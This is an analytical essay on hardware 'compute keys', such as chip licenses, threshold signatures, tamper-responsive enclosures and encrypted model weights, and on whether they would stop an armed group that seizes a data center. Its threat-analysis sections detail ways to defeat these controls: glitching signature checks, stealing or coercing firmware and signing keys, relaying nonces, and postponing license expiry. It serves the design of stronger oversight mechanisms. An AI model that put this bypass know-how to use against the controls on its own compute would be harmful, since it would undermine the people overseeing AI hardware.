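# AI Compute Keys and the Armed Seizure of Data Centers

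## What compute keys are and how an armed seizure differs from a procedural takeover

A compute key is a power to permit or refuse the use of the hardware that trains and runs large AI models. The keyholder can be a person, a company board, a regulator or a foreign government. Some keyholders would vote, while others would hold a cryptographic key whose signature the hardware checks before it runs. Researchers have discussed dividing such powers among several parties since at least 2020, mainly so that no developer or state could start a dangerous AI project alone. An armed group occupying a data center is an unusually hard case for any such arrangement, because the group has no reason to follow the procedure through which keyholders exercise their power.

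Suppose a company requires its board's approval for any very large computing job, and the board refuses one. A chief executive who wants to run it anyway could call another vote or persuade the shareholders to replace two directors. Until she succeeds, the engineers have no valid approval and the job doesn't run. If soldiers instead occupy the building and order the operators to run the job, the board's refusal no longer stops it, because the refusal depended on the operators honoring it, and they now obey the soldiers.

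The chief executive is attempting a procedural takeover, in which she tries to gain control of the decision through the rules that govern it. The soldiers are carrying out an armed seizure, in which they bypass those rules and physically occupy a data center by force. Once they hold the site, they are its captor. A safeguard against the chief executive can fail against the captor. Staggered terms for directors or a two-thirds majority requirement make a board hard to outvote, but they don't stop a captor who ignores the board's votes. Conversely, a chip that runs only with a signature from the board's chair would stop a captor who cannot obtain that signature, but it would run for a chief executive who gets an ally appointed as chair, because the signing key passes on with the office.

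### What the building contains

The most expensive things in the building are the accelerators, chips built for the calculations that train and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that large-scale AI work often takes thousands of these chips, joined into one cluster that draws a lot of electricity. So a captor also needs the network between the chips, the power supply and people who know how to operate all of it. The storage systems hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

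Weights are the only thing on the site that a captor can copy and take away. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American policy research organization RAND, covers dozens of ways to attack them, from simple social engineering to military takeover. It calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organization because a thief who has them can abuse the model almost without restraint. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it did, and changing its behavior can also be cheap. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model with public weights, for $200 using a single chip. A captor who obtains readable weights can therefore run the model on other hardware, which a lock on the seized accelerators does not affect.

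Compute keys give more control over some of these assets than others. An accelerator can be designed to run only with an operating license, a signed message that lets it run for a set time or amount of work. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading the license check over thousands of small circuits on each chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a supervising processor beside the chip in a sealed enclosure that wipes its secrets when someone tampers with it.

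Keys can also control how chips are networked. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes pods of chips authorized to connect only with one another and, as an alternative, a cap on the number of connected chips, which an authority could lower later. Encrypting traffic between chips would have a similar effect, since whoever supplies the decryption keys decides how many chips can work together. These methods would probably not be equally effective against a captor. A fixed pod would keep working for anyone who seized it whole. A cap that someone outside can lower, or keys that someone outside must renew, would at least let that person break up the cluster, though a new cap would have to reach the chips to take effect.

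The lock for the weights is encryption, but the chip that runs the model has to be able to read them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends confidential computing, which protects data even while the chip is using it. Confidential computing relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data secret from whoever operates the machine. It also relies on attestation, a statement signed by the chip about what hardware and software is running. A keyholder elsewhere could then release the decryption key only to chips that attest to approved software.

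None of this applies to the electricity or the staff. A utility can cut the power from outside, but people at a substation have to do it, and the same armed group may be threatening them too. The data center's staff can refuse to work, but a captor can threaten them.

### Votes and signatures

A vote-only keyholder can refuse, but the refusal takes effect only if other people obey it. The board in the example is a vote-only keyholder. So is a national regulator with a statutory veto, if its refusal only leads an official to notify the operator. Legal standing doesn't affect the classification. A hardware-enforced keyholder must supply a cryptographic signature, or a share of one, before the hardware will run.

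Many real controls fall between these descriptions because they are implemented in software. Cloud companies routinely suspend customers' accounts, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classes this kind of access control as deployable today. It works because the provider's own administrators leave it in place. Sastry and colleagues agree that data-center software could enforce such rules and see its flexibility as an advantage, but warn that malicious actors can easily modify it. They argue that controls in the chip are likely to be harder to tamper with and stay with the chip whoever owns it. In an armed seizure, a keyholder whose consent is checked only by replaceable software therefore belongs with the voters, because an administrator can be forced at gunpoint to remove the check.

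The hardware-enforced kind depends on digital signatures. A signer generates two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and changing even one character of the message makes the check fail. In a sound scheme, nobody can feasibly derive the private key from the public one. An accelerator that checks licenses therefore needs to contain only the public key, so a captor could in principle read out every number in the chip and still be unable to sign a license. The remaining points of attack are the check itself, which the captor might disable, and the stored public key, which the captor might replace.

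A password has to be entered into the machine, so whoever controls the machine can record it and use it again. A signature can be recorded too, but it covers only one message. If that message includes an expiry date or a random number that the chip has just generated, the license stops working once the date passes or the chip generates a new number.

Several keyholders can share such a lock through a k-of-n threshold, which means that any k of the n keyholders can authorize use, but fewer than k cannot. The simplest way to build one is to give each keyholder a separate key and have the chip count valid signatures. Another is to split one signing key into shares. In a 2-of-n split, the secret can be the height at which a sloping line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, with each keyholder given one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single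 point is consistent with every possible height. Higher thresholds use curves that take more points to determine. Threshold signature schemes also let keyholders sign jointly without anyone assembling the whole key.

The arithmetic of refusal follows directly. If k consents are necessary, then n − k + 1 refusals are enough to block:

| Rule | Consents needed to run | Refusals enough to block |
|---|---|---|
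| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |

A captor cannot produce a license without stealing at least k keys or coercing their holders. If all three of three keys are required, one keyholder beyond the captor's reach can block the license, but one lost key or dead keyholder also stops the machines for everyone. If any two of the three are enough, the system survives the loss of one key, but a captor needs only two.

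All of this assumes that the hardware enforces the threshold. Suppose a council of nine votes by the 5-of-9 rule and then instructs one administrator, who holds the only signing key. A captor needs only the administrator, so the threshold is effectively 1-of-1. The council members are vote-only keyholders, however much cryptography protects the signing step.

### From shared execution control to signed training runs

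An early form of the idea appears in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a survey of 29 research directions for reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. One direction, "shareable execution control", would give each stakeholder control over some part of a system's operation. ARCHES describes two imaginary laboratories, the Alpha Institute and the Beta Institute. Alpha worries about the risks Beta might take with a new technology, so it offers Beta some direct control over Alpha's use of it in return for the same control over Beta's, in the hope that neither will race the other. The paper's simplest example is a computer that will not run a program until several users have entered passwords.

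Because of general worries about cybersecurity, Critch and Krueger suggest physically dividing a system's components among the stakeholders, in addition to using cryptography. They cite a 2018 method by Martic and colleagues for separating a trained AI system into parts. Their concern was hacking, but the suggestion also applies to armed seizure, because soldiers who took one building would get only one part. They leave open how many people it should take to stop a system. A shutdown might require every overseer's agreement for some systems and only one overseer's order for others.

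A shutdown order works only if it reaches the data center and something on site acts on it, so a captor inside can block it by cutting the line. A fail-closed system stops on its own when its authorization runs out, so cutting the line does not help the captor. Distant keyholders are therefore in a much better position if the machines need their repeated consent than if they only have the right to object.

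In 2024, Sastry and 18 colleagues from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities proposed applying shared control to AI chips, which they called multiparty control. Several parties would share a "start switch" for large training runs and for risky uses of finished models. The parties would have digital "votes" and "vetoes", and modified chips would begin processing a workload only when all the parties had signed it. Within one country, the parties might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, as a precedent.

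They call technical enforcement of this kind "highly speculative", describe its feasibility and robustness as unproven, and leave out many of the engineering details that would decide whether it could withstand attack. Only a footnote addresses the point that matters most in a seizure, whether someone holding the chips could bypass the controls. They note there that features that make chips hard to manufacture also make them hard to modify afterwards, so "the hope" is that an untrustworthy possessor would find the controls difficult and expensive to get around. That expectation is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that a chip would hold out against a captor with skilled engineers and several months. They also want the chip controls to operate alongside traditional enforcement, which may already have failed in a seizure.

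A start switch also can't stop a job that is already running. Captors may be content to use a model that the data center was serving to customers when the soldiers arrived, and unless the approval expires, keyholders get no further chance to refuse. In *d/acc* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin avoids this by requiring weekly consent. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if three major international bodies all sign every week, at least one of them without military ties. He wants the rule in hardware partly because governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety regulation, and a technical lock is harder to waive than a legal one.

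Buterin designed the scheme to slow AI development worldwide in an emergency, cutting available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, so it is poorly suited to stopping a group that has seized one data center. The signatures would be the same for every device, so the signers could not license one machine without licensing all of them. To deny a license to one seized data center, they would have to shut down every other site as well. The three international bodies that sign might do this for a day, but it is doubtful that they would do it for a month to contain a coup in a single country. A lock meant for seizures would presumably need site-specific licenses, which would sacrifice the equal treatment that Buterin values.

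*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a proposed treaty among the states that produce advanced chips, under which multiparty control could be a required built-in feature. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026, found no prototype of multiparty control, and gave it the lowest of four feasibility ratings, below single-authority off-switches. He lists as an open problem what the system should do when a signatory does not respond. If silence eventually counts as consent, a captor in a seizure can obtain it by cutting a keyholder's communications, but if silence counts as refusal, a broken cable or an illness can halt a lawful operator.

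### Who gains power from a veto

Sastry and colleagues say that multiparty control diffuses power by preventing a lone actor from taking a step with enormous consequences for everyone else. They say it also concentrates power, because each party with a veto can block a technical advance by itself. They add that well-meant systems with many vetoes have obstructed progress in the past, including progress toward the aims the vetoes were meant to serve.

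A single keyholder's veto, which can frustrate an impatient developer, could also deny a captor the use of the machines. But under an all-must-sign rule, soldiers could leave the data center alone, seize one keyholder's office, and stop everyone else's accelerators. Critch and Krueger foresaw this kind of abuse, noting that where a society depends on an AI system, a malicious actor who gained access to its shutdown mechanism could use it as a threat. They recommend giving such access only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions and making it revocable. Revocation helps against a captured keyholder, but somebody has to hold the power to revoke, and that power is also open to a procedural takeover.

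The number of vetoes on paper is therefore a poor guide to what a captor can do, which depends on whose refusal still stops the machines when nobody on site obeys the rules. No published study appears to examine the seizure of a data center that operates under compute keys, so the answer has to be inferred from research on chips, locks and coups.

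## Design studies: how chips can require the consent of several parties

Researchers have worked out in some detail how a chip could be made to stop running unless someone permits it. Nearly all of that work assumes one authorizer, the body that grants permission, and leaves adding more parties as a later extension. The single-authorizer designs still determine much of what a quorum, the minimum number of keyholders who must agree, could achieve against a captor, because the captor can attack the chip's locking mechanism as well as the keyholders.

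### One license cycle

The design that James Petrie sets out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout an accelerator. Each block does a simple piece of the chip's ordinary work, and the chip gives wrong results without it. The smallest example is a switch that reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for a 0 and right for a 1. The block does this work only while it has permission, which it obtains in a repeating cycle:

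1. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The chip's owner passes the nonce to the authorizer.
2. The authorizer signs the nonce with a private key and sends it back. The signed nonce is the license.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance, a stored count of permitted operations.
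4. Each operation lowers the count by one. At zero the block stops, and it starts again only after another valid license arrives.

The nonce keeps a captor from reusing old licenses. Each one is 128 bits long, and Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches any approved earlier at about 1 in 10²⁵, assuming a million chips and five years of twice-daily licenses. (The inputs he lists actually give a chance ten times smaller.)

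Most of a block's circuitry checks the signature. This takes about 9,000 logic gates, which Petrie converts to roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use 400 million transistors, or about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100, a widely used Nvidia accelerator. With that many blocks, the captor has to get past most of them on each chip without damaging the work they do, and repeat this on thousands of chips.

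Petrie mainly considers an attack by a non-state group that has about a billion dollars and is secretly trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He treats a state that openly attacks chips in its possession as a harder, "ambitious" case. A captor who controls a national government would resemble that state. A militia without chip engineers would be much weaker than either opponent.

The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, explains that keeping an unused allowance through a shutdown is hard because the chip needs memory that it can rewrite but outsiders can't. With ordinary memory, a captor could copy the contents while the allowance was full, use it up and then write the old copy back.

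A lawful operator loses some licensed time to the reset at every restart. In a seizure, the reset would probably help the keyholders, because even a brief power cut would erase the chips' remaining allowance. The captor would then need new licenses, unless batteries or generators at the site had kept the chips running.

The embedded design stores the public key in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory sets permanently when it makes the chip, so that a captor can't replace the key. This also prevents anyone from revoking it. If a captor steals the matching private key, the chips will accept forged licenses for the rest of their working lives. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends separate keys for separate batches of chips, so that one stolen key doesn't unlock every chip.

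Separate keys would also help with a problem that the design creates when soldiers hold one site among many. A block that holds no secret can't sign its nonce, so the authorizer receives only a random number and can't tell which chip produced it. A captor could send nonces from the seized chips to an accomplice at a lawful data center, who would submit them as if they were local. An authorizer who knew how many chips the lawful site had could limit this traffic but couldn't identify the seized chips.

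If each site had its own key, licenses issued for one site would fail at another. Some of the alternative blocks in the paper would also prevent licenses from working across sites. Each of these blocks shares a secret key with the authorizer, and if every block's key is different, the authorizer has to know which block it is licensing. However, the chip then contains secrets that a captor can try to extract.

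### Firmware locks and sealed enclosures

Embedded blocks require new chips, but the 2024 paper proposes a lock that a manufacturer could load onto existing chips as firmware, the low-level code that runs on a device's components. The chip would have to verify the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, reject older versions, and keep a few records in memory that outsiders can't alter. Petrie infers from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 has these features, though he couldn't tell how much of the protected memory was free.

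In this scheme, a license is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number and permits a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, about a week of work at 1.7 billion cycles per second. The chip records the serial number of each license it uses and afterward accepts only licenses with higher numbers.

Serial numbers prevent a license from being reused, but they also let an operator collect licenses in advance. A captor who found 50 unused week-long licenses for every chip could run the site for 50 weeks without contacting a keyholder. Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licenses only after a chip has attested that it used the old ones. He also describes a variant in which the chip sends a fresh random request at each start-up, much as the embedded blocks do.

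A more serious weakness is that the manufacturer, which may not be one of the keyholders, can bypass the licensing. The regulator's public key is stored in the firmware, and the chip accepts firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Whoever controls the manufacturer's signing key can therefore issue firmware with a different public key or no license check. Petrie warns that an attacker could steal this key or get an employee to create modified firmware. To protect against theft of the regulator's key, he suggests that several regulators, or perhaps two thirds of an approved group, sign each license, but this does not protect the manufacturer's key. Soldiers in the manufacturer's home country might seize the office where the company signs its firmware and so bypass a quorum of any size.

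Firmware also relies on whatever physical protection the chip already has. In *Part II* of a three-part report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a common attack on firmware. The attacker loads altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds.

Their own proposal is the supervising processor, which they call a guarantee processor and place in a sealed enclosure. In the version they favor, all data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator pass through it, so it can block work without relying on the accelerator's own circuits. They distinguish a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows afterwards that someone has opened it, from a tamper-responsive one, which immediately erases secrets or disables the accelerator.

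Evidence of tampering is sufficient for checking what an accelerator has done, because an owner who wants to appear honest will avoid leaving traces. A guarantee about future use needs a tamper response, because an owner who no longer cares about detection could otherwise remove the guarantee processor and keep using the accelerator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* uses the term "openly adversarial" for settings in which attackers spend heavily and don't mind discovery. Armed captors fit that description, since everyone already knows they hold the building.

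This makes one of Ansari's recommendations a poor fit for seizures. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence, as international nuclear inspections do, because absolute protection is unrealistic. That standard is sensible for a treaty whose members want to look compliant. But keyholders could learn of an armed seizure from the news, so a broken seal would only confirm it.

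An accelerator whose keys have been erased can't sign attestations or read encrypted weights, but its arithmetic circuits may still work. Petrie and Aarne therefore want tampering to disable the accelerator permanently before the attacker can remove the guarantee processor. They suggest capacitors that discharge a damaging voltage into the chip, or large numbers of antifuses, which are tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently. A more experimental option is nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy circuits. A battery would keep the sensors working if someone cut the power.

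Such an enclosure is difficult to build around an AI chip, which can give off 1,200 watts of heat. Air or coolant has to pass through the wall, and every opening is a possible way in for an attacker. Petrie and Aarne conclude from the public literature that nation-state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, although they find the cost per device hard to estimate. That cost matters a great deal to a captor who needs thousands of chips.

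Ansari finds that embedded blocks are exposed across the chip, with no sealed boundary around them, while the enclosed processor is easier to protect physically but is a single point of failure. A manufacturer could use both designs, and a captor would then have to open the enclosure without triggering it before attacking the blocks.

Even a lock that works may leave a captor with some usable computing power, because an expired license may only slow a chip. Ansari cites a RAND proposal in which performance drops to 1 percent of normal. Ten thousand seized chips would then do roughly the work of 100, which rules out large training runs but could be enough to run a finished model for a small group of users.

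*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* discusses a "baseline ruleset", a set of uses that no authority can revoke. It might permit small clusters, or particular models that authorities have signed as safe. The ruleset is meant to limit the licensing authority's power over owners, and most chips that serve finished models could work without a license. A captor could therefore also keep using an approved model indefinitely, with its safeguards in place.

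### Where the quorum sits

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the authorizer's key. They could do so in at least four ways, and each gives a captor something different to seize. The comparison in the table is an inference from how each arrangement works. The last column assumes that the captor can't disable the chips' license check, because a captor who could would not need a signature under any arrangement.

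| Arrangement | What the chip checks | What a captor could seize to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Keyholders vote, then one administrator signs | One signature | The administrator, or the signing key |
| A hardware security module applies the quorum rule | One signature | The module, if the captor can extract its key or change its rule |
| Keyholders sign jointly with separate shares of one key | One signature | Any place that holds k shares or a leftover copy of the whole key |
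| Keyholders sign separately and the chip counts | k signatures | Any place that holds k of the private keys |

If the parties vote and one administrator then signs, the captor has a single target, as in the example of the council of nine. But the administrator may be far from the data center and under another government's protection, which would make the key harder to seize.

A hardware security module, a hardened device that stores cryptographic keys and signs with them under set rules, can enforce the vote. It might sign a license only after five of nine keyholders had presented smart cards, so capturing one keyholder would not be enough to get a license. But the whole key is still inside one machine, and soldiers who carry it away can try to break it open for as long as they like. They can also threaten whoever is able to reset the rule. If the module is in the data center, a single raid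 captures both it and the chips.

These devices are among the best-protected machines on sale. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. They knew of no publicly reported break of these four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. It is unclear how well the devices would withstand an attack by a state.

If someone destroyed every copy of the key, all the chips that depended on it would stop for good, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends encrypted backups in several places. But each backup contains the whole key, so an official who could decrypt one alone could bypass the main module's quorum rule.

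In joint signing, each keyholder uses a share of the key to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into a signature that looks ordinary. The embedded blocks could verify it without circuit changes, since they would still check one signature against one public key. The keyholders would have to generate the key jointly before the factory fixed its public half in the chips. If an official generated a normal key and split it later, that official might still have a copy of the whole key.

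The shares also have to actually be kept in different places. If nine agencies store theirs with the same cloud company, a captor has only one target to attack. The finished signature usually doesn't show who took part, so the remaining keyholders might see licenses arriving at the seized site without knowing which of their colleagues the captor had coerced.

The chip can also count separate signatures itself. Petrie and Aarne give a short program that does this for updates to the guarantee processor's rules, and the same check would work for licenses. The program ignores signatures from unknown signers and repeat signatures from the same signer. It checks each remaining signature against the signer's public key and accepts the update once it has found k valid ones.

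Having the chip count signatures takes little extra memory. Nine public keys of 512 bits each come to about 4,600 bits, which is small beside a block of 40,000 transistors. It takes longer, because the block has to verify each signature in turn, but it lets the chip apply rules that treat keyholders differently. For example, the chip could require three signatures, including at least one from abroad, so that a captor who had captured every domestic keyholder would still have no license.

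The rule for how many governments must sign matters as much as where the signatures are counted. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions licenses that all or a majority of a group of governments must sign, and licenses that any one of them could issue. Under the last rule, a captor needs only one sympathetic government in the group to issue a license.

A captor could also get around the quorum for licenses if updates required fewer consents. In Petrie and Aarne's design, an update can change the authorized signers and how many of them must agree. They suggest requiring a supermajority for updates to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within a fixed range. If an update needed three consents and a license needed five, a captor would try to obtain the three and then rewrite the license rule. Storing the public keys in mask ROM avoids this problem,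 but then nobody can replace a keyholder who has died or changed sides.

The need to automate signing is a problem for every arrangement. A site with 10,000 accelerators and 1,000 security blocks in each would produce 10 million nonces for every round of licenses. No official could check them individually, so each keyholder would need a server that signs in bulk. If the server keeps signing until someone turns it off, it will sign licenses for the seized site until the keyholder hears about the seizure and stops it. Requiring a person to approve each batch would fix that, but it would create regular work for the keyholder and interrupt the operator whenever the keyholder is late.

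To keep a broken connection from halting lawful operators, the embedded design uses licenses that last for days and allows new ones to be delivered in an emergency by satellite or physical storage device. A captor could get licenses the same way if the keyholders agreed to sign them, so cutting the site's internet connection would add little to the keyholders' refusal to sign.

### Locks on model weights

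A lock on the chips can't protect copied weights, so the weights need their own lock, based on encryption and attestation. Published designs include most of the parts, and a complete procedure might combine them as follows.

The site's storage system holds only encrypted weights. When a server starts, its accelerator reports what software it is running and signs the report with a private key from the factory. A keyholder elsewhere compares the report with a list of approved software. If they match, the keyholder sends the key that decrypts the weights, encrypted so that only that accelerator can read it. The accelerator decrypts the weights inside protected memory and loses the key when it powers off. Several keyholders could also share control by splitting the key so that the accelerator needs k shares to rebuild it.

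*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a related arrangement without the outside keyholder. An accelerator encrypts the weights before they leave it, so that only specified other accelerators can decrypt them. This would protect the weights from a thief who copied the files, but not from a captor who held the specified accelerators, since those could decrypt the weights without anyone else's consent.

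Petrie and Aarne give two versions of a procedure for forming clusters, which differ in the same way. In one, each guarantee processor asks an outside body for permission before it sends data to other accelerators. The body replies with a certificate and the public keys of the accelerators it has approved, and the processors use those keys to set up encrypted connections. In the other, each processor looks up the public keys in a local table. The outside body could stop soldiers who took the site from forming clusters, but with the local table they could form them freely.

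The same paper estimates that encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fast links to other accelerators would take computation equal to about 3 percent of the chip's capacity. Encrypting all traffic to and from its main memory would take about 11 percent. Dedicated circuits could do this work, so the overhead is probably acceptable for connections between chips and less clearly so for memory.

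A lock on the weights can't replace a lock on the chips either. With only the weights locked, a captor can load a publicly available model onto the seized accelerators or train a new one. A weight lock also can't stop a model that is already running when the soldiers arrive, because the keyholders have already sent the key and the weights are decrypted. A chip lock will still stop that model once the allowance runs out.

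Encrypting model weights and licensing chips differ most in how much hardware a captor has to defeat. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to steal data, while escaping a license rule could mean modifying thousands or millions of them. Bypassing the license on one accelerator would unlock only that accelerator. But a captor who extracted the attestation key from a single accelerator might be able to imitate an approved machine, request the key to the weights and obtain a readable copy. To prevent this, the outside keyholders would have to realize that the site had fallen before the request arrived, and refuse it.

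Existing products offer only part of this protection. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne noted that Nvidia didn't claim its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. In April 2026 Ansari, relying on a 2025 description, reported that the technology also didn't yet cover jobs spread over several accelerators, though Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would. Large models usually run on many accelerators, so protection limited to one would leave their weights exposed as they moved between chips.

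### How close the designs are to use

The four-point scale in Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy is based on technology readiness levels, which engineers use to describe progress from a basic idea (1) to a working system (9). Hardware off-switches are in the second-lowest category (levels 2 to 3), meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Multiparty control has the lowest rating (level 1), which is for concepts without a clear path to implementation. Ansari drew the ratings from published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

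The low rating for multiparty control has more to do with the whole system than with its cryptography, since counting signatures takes only a few lines of code. Most of the unsolved problems Ansari lists concern how the system would be run, including how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, and how much delay their approval would add. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* likewise describes issuing licenses as mainly a policy question, to which engineers could contribute systems that let several parties issue them together.

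Licensing by a single company is much closer to practice. The same report cites Intel On Demand, which sells licenses that unlock functions already in a customer's chips. This product shows that customers will accept a chip that checks for permission. It provides little evidence of resistance to attack, since a company that wants a few extra functions can pay for them instead of attacking the chip.

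Estimates of the time needed vary with how deeply the lock goes into the chip:

| Kind of lock | Estimated time | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware on existing chips | About 6 months, or up to a year | A robust version, then first deployment |
| Guarantee processor by firmware or retrofit | 2 to 4 years | Deployment, if integration is straightforward |
| Guarantee processor built into new accelerators | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Design, production and displacement of older accelerators |

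Petrie made the firmware estimate in 2024 and called it rough because the internal designs of AI chips are not public. The other two estimates come from Petrie and Aarne. In their longest estimate, changing all the leading accelerator designs takes 1 to 4 years, and it takes another 2.7 to 3.9 years for new accelerators to replace the old ones. They base the replacement time on data from the research institute Epoch AI.

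Ansari cites an earlier estimate by Aarne and colleagues of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. The two ranges agree fairly well, but Onni Aarne worked on both, so they aren't independent.

The timeline starts only when a chip manufacturer begins serious work on built-in locks. If one had begun at the end of 2026, chips with these locks would dominate advanced AI development sometime between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Slower growth in chip production would delay this, because the share of older accelerators would fall more slowly.

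Even then, many unlocked accelerators would remain. Petrie and Aarne count an older generation as displaced when it is no longer useful for developing the most advanced models, but those accelerators can still run finished models for years. Someone who seized a data center with both old and new machines could use the old ones, whatever the keyholders of the new ones decided.

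## Threat analysis: which keyholders count once the site is taken

A keyholder's refusal may not stop a captor, even if the lock on the chip works perfectly. The captor may find the key, threaten the person who holds it, or obtain a different key that the chip also accepts. Published threat models only partly cover these dangers.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes covert adversaries, who want to break the rules unnoticed, from overt ones, who break them openly. For domestic regulation, it assumes a covert adversary. A company that cheats can involve only a few trusted employees because it has to fear whistleblowers. A state that openly breaks a treaty could have thousands of experts look for a flaw and then exploit it across all its accelerators. Armed captors are overt adversaries even when they are domestic, so the threat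 model for domestic regulation doesn't fit them.

Petrie and Aarne consider a system secure enough if getting around it would take most actors more money and effort than it is worth to them. That standard is sensible when the threat is a company that cheats to save money. But a group trying to take over a country may expect to gain so much that no realistic amount of money or effort would deter it.

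Their list of attacks and the one in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* both include the theft of authorization keys, but neither discusses forcing a keyholder to sign. Technical papers also tend to leave open who the keyholders should be. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* treats that decision as out of scope. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, assesses only technical feasibility and sets aside conflicts over law and sovereignty.

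### Five conditions for an effective refusal

The threat models suggest a test, though none of these papers states it and it is an inference from them. A keyholder can constrain a captor only if all five of these conditions hold:

1. The hardware itself checks the keyholder's consent.
2. The key and all its backups are outside the captor's reach.
3. The captor can't coerce the keyholder into signing.
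4. The chip fails closed, so that it stops when its authorization runs out.
5. No other key overrides the keyholder's.

Under a threshold rule that requires approval from k of n keyholders, one refusal may not be enough. At least n − k + 1 keyholders must be both out of reach and safe from coercion.

A captor's reach depends on who the captor is. A militia may control one building and the road to it. A military junta may also control the ministries, courts and company offices in the capital, and a captor who commands the whole state can search every vault in the country. A key held by a regulator in the capital could therefore stop the militia but not the junta.

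A chip designed to fail closed can still be easy to keep running. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the same report, proposes giving each version of a chip's rules a limited lifetime, for example three months, after which the chip locks. A new version needs the signatures of all the approvers, who would mostly be major states. So that one approver can't block the others by refusing to sign, a smaller group could extend the current version, and in the simplest case a single approver could do so. In that case, a captor who controlled one approver could postpone the expiry indefinitely, and keyholders could not rely on it to stop a seized site.

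A component supplier that is easily overlooked as a keyholder may hold the key that overrides all the others. Petrie and Aarne point out that several manufacturers supply components for each accelerator, often with their own firmware. They suggest running the guarantee logic on the network controller, which connects the accelerator to the rest of the cluster. Whoever signs that controller's firmware could then remove the license check.

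Aarne and Petrie describe a design that would avoid a single override. Two rival blocs each build a security processor, all data passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A captor who controlled one bloc's manufacturer could alter only one of the processors. The part that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both blocs trusted, perhaps one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

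### How many keys a captor needs

A k-of-n rule withstands k − 1 captured keys, because the captor is still one short, and n − k lost keys, because k remain. These two numbers add up to n − 1, so raising the threshold by one protects against one more captured key but allows one fewer lost key.

In a seizure, a captured key is usually also lost to lawful sites elsewhere, since the captor can refuse to sign for them. If the captor takes c of the n keys, the number of signatures required, k, must be at least c + 1 to stop the captor. The remaining n − c keyholders must also be able to supply k signatures to keep the lawful sites running, so n must be at least 2c + 1. Nine keys can therefore withstand at most four captures, and only under a 5-of-9 rule.

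That protection depends on where the keyholders are. If six of the nine work in the capital, a junta that takes the city has one more key than the five it needs. The three keyholders abroad can't stop it, and they are too few to license lawful sites elsewhere. If no country has more than four keyholders, a captor who controls an entire country is still one key short, and the other five can go on licensing other sites. But a friendly government might supply the missing key.

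The table compares four ways of distributing nine keys. It assumes that the captor takes the country with the most keys and that any ally has the next most.

| Rule | Keys in each country | Captor alone | Captor with one ally | Can the others license lawful sites after the captor acts alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 6, 1, 1, 1 | Can sign (6) | Can sign (7) | No (3 left) |
| 5 of 9 | 4, 3, 2 | Cannot sign (4) | Can sign (7) | Yes (5 left) |
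| 5 of 9 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | Cannot sign (2) | Cannot sign (4) | Yes (7 left) |
| 7 of 9 | 3, 3, 3 | Cannot sign (3) | Cannot sign (6) | No (6 left) |

Concentration matters so much because a threshold protects best against captures that happen independently. If, for illustration, each of nine keyholders has an independent 20 percent chance of being captured, the captor gets five or more keys about 2 percent of the time. If six of the keyholders share a building that has a 20 percent chance of being seized, the captor gets enough keys at least 20 percent of the time.

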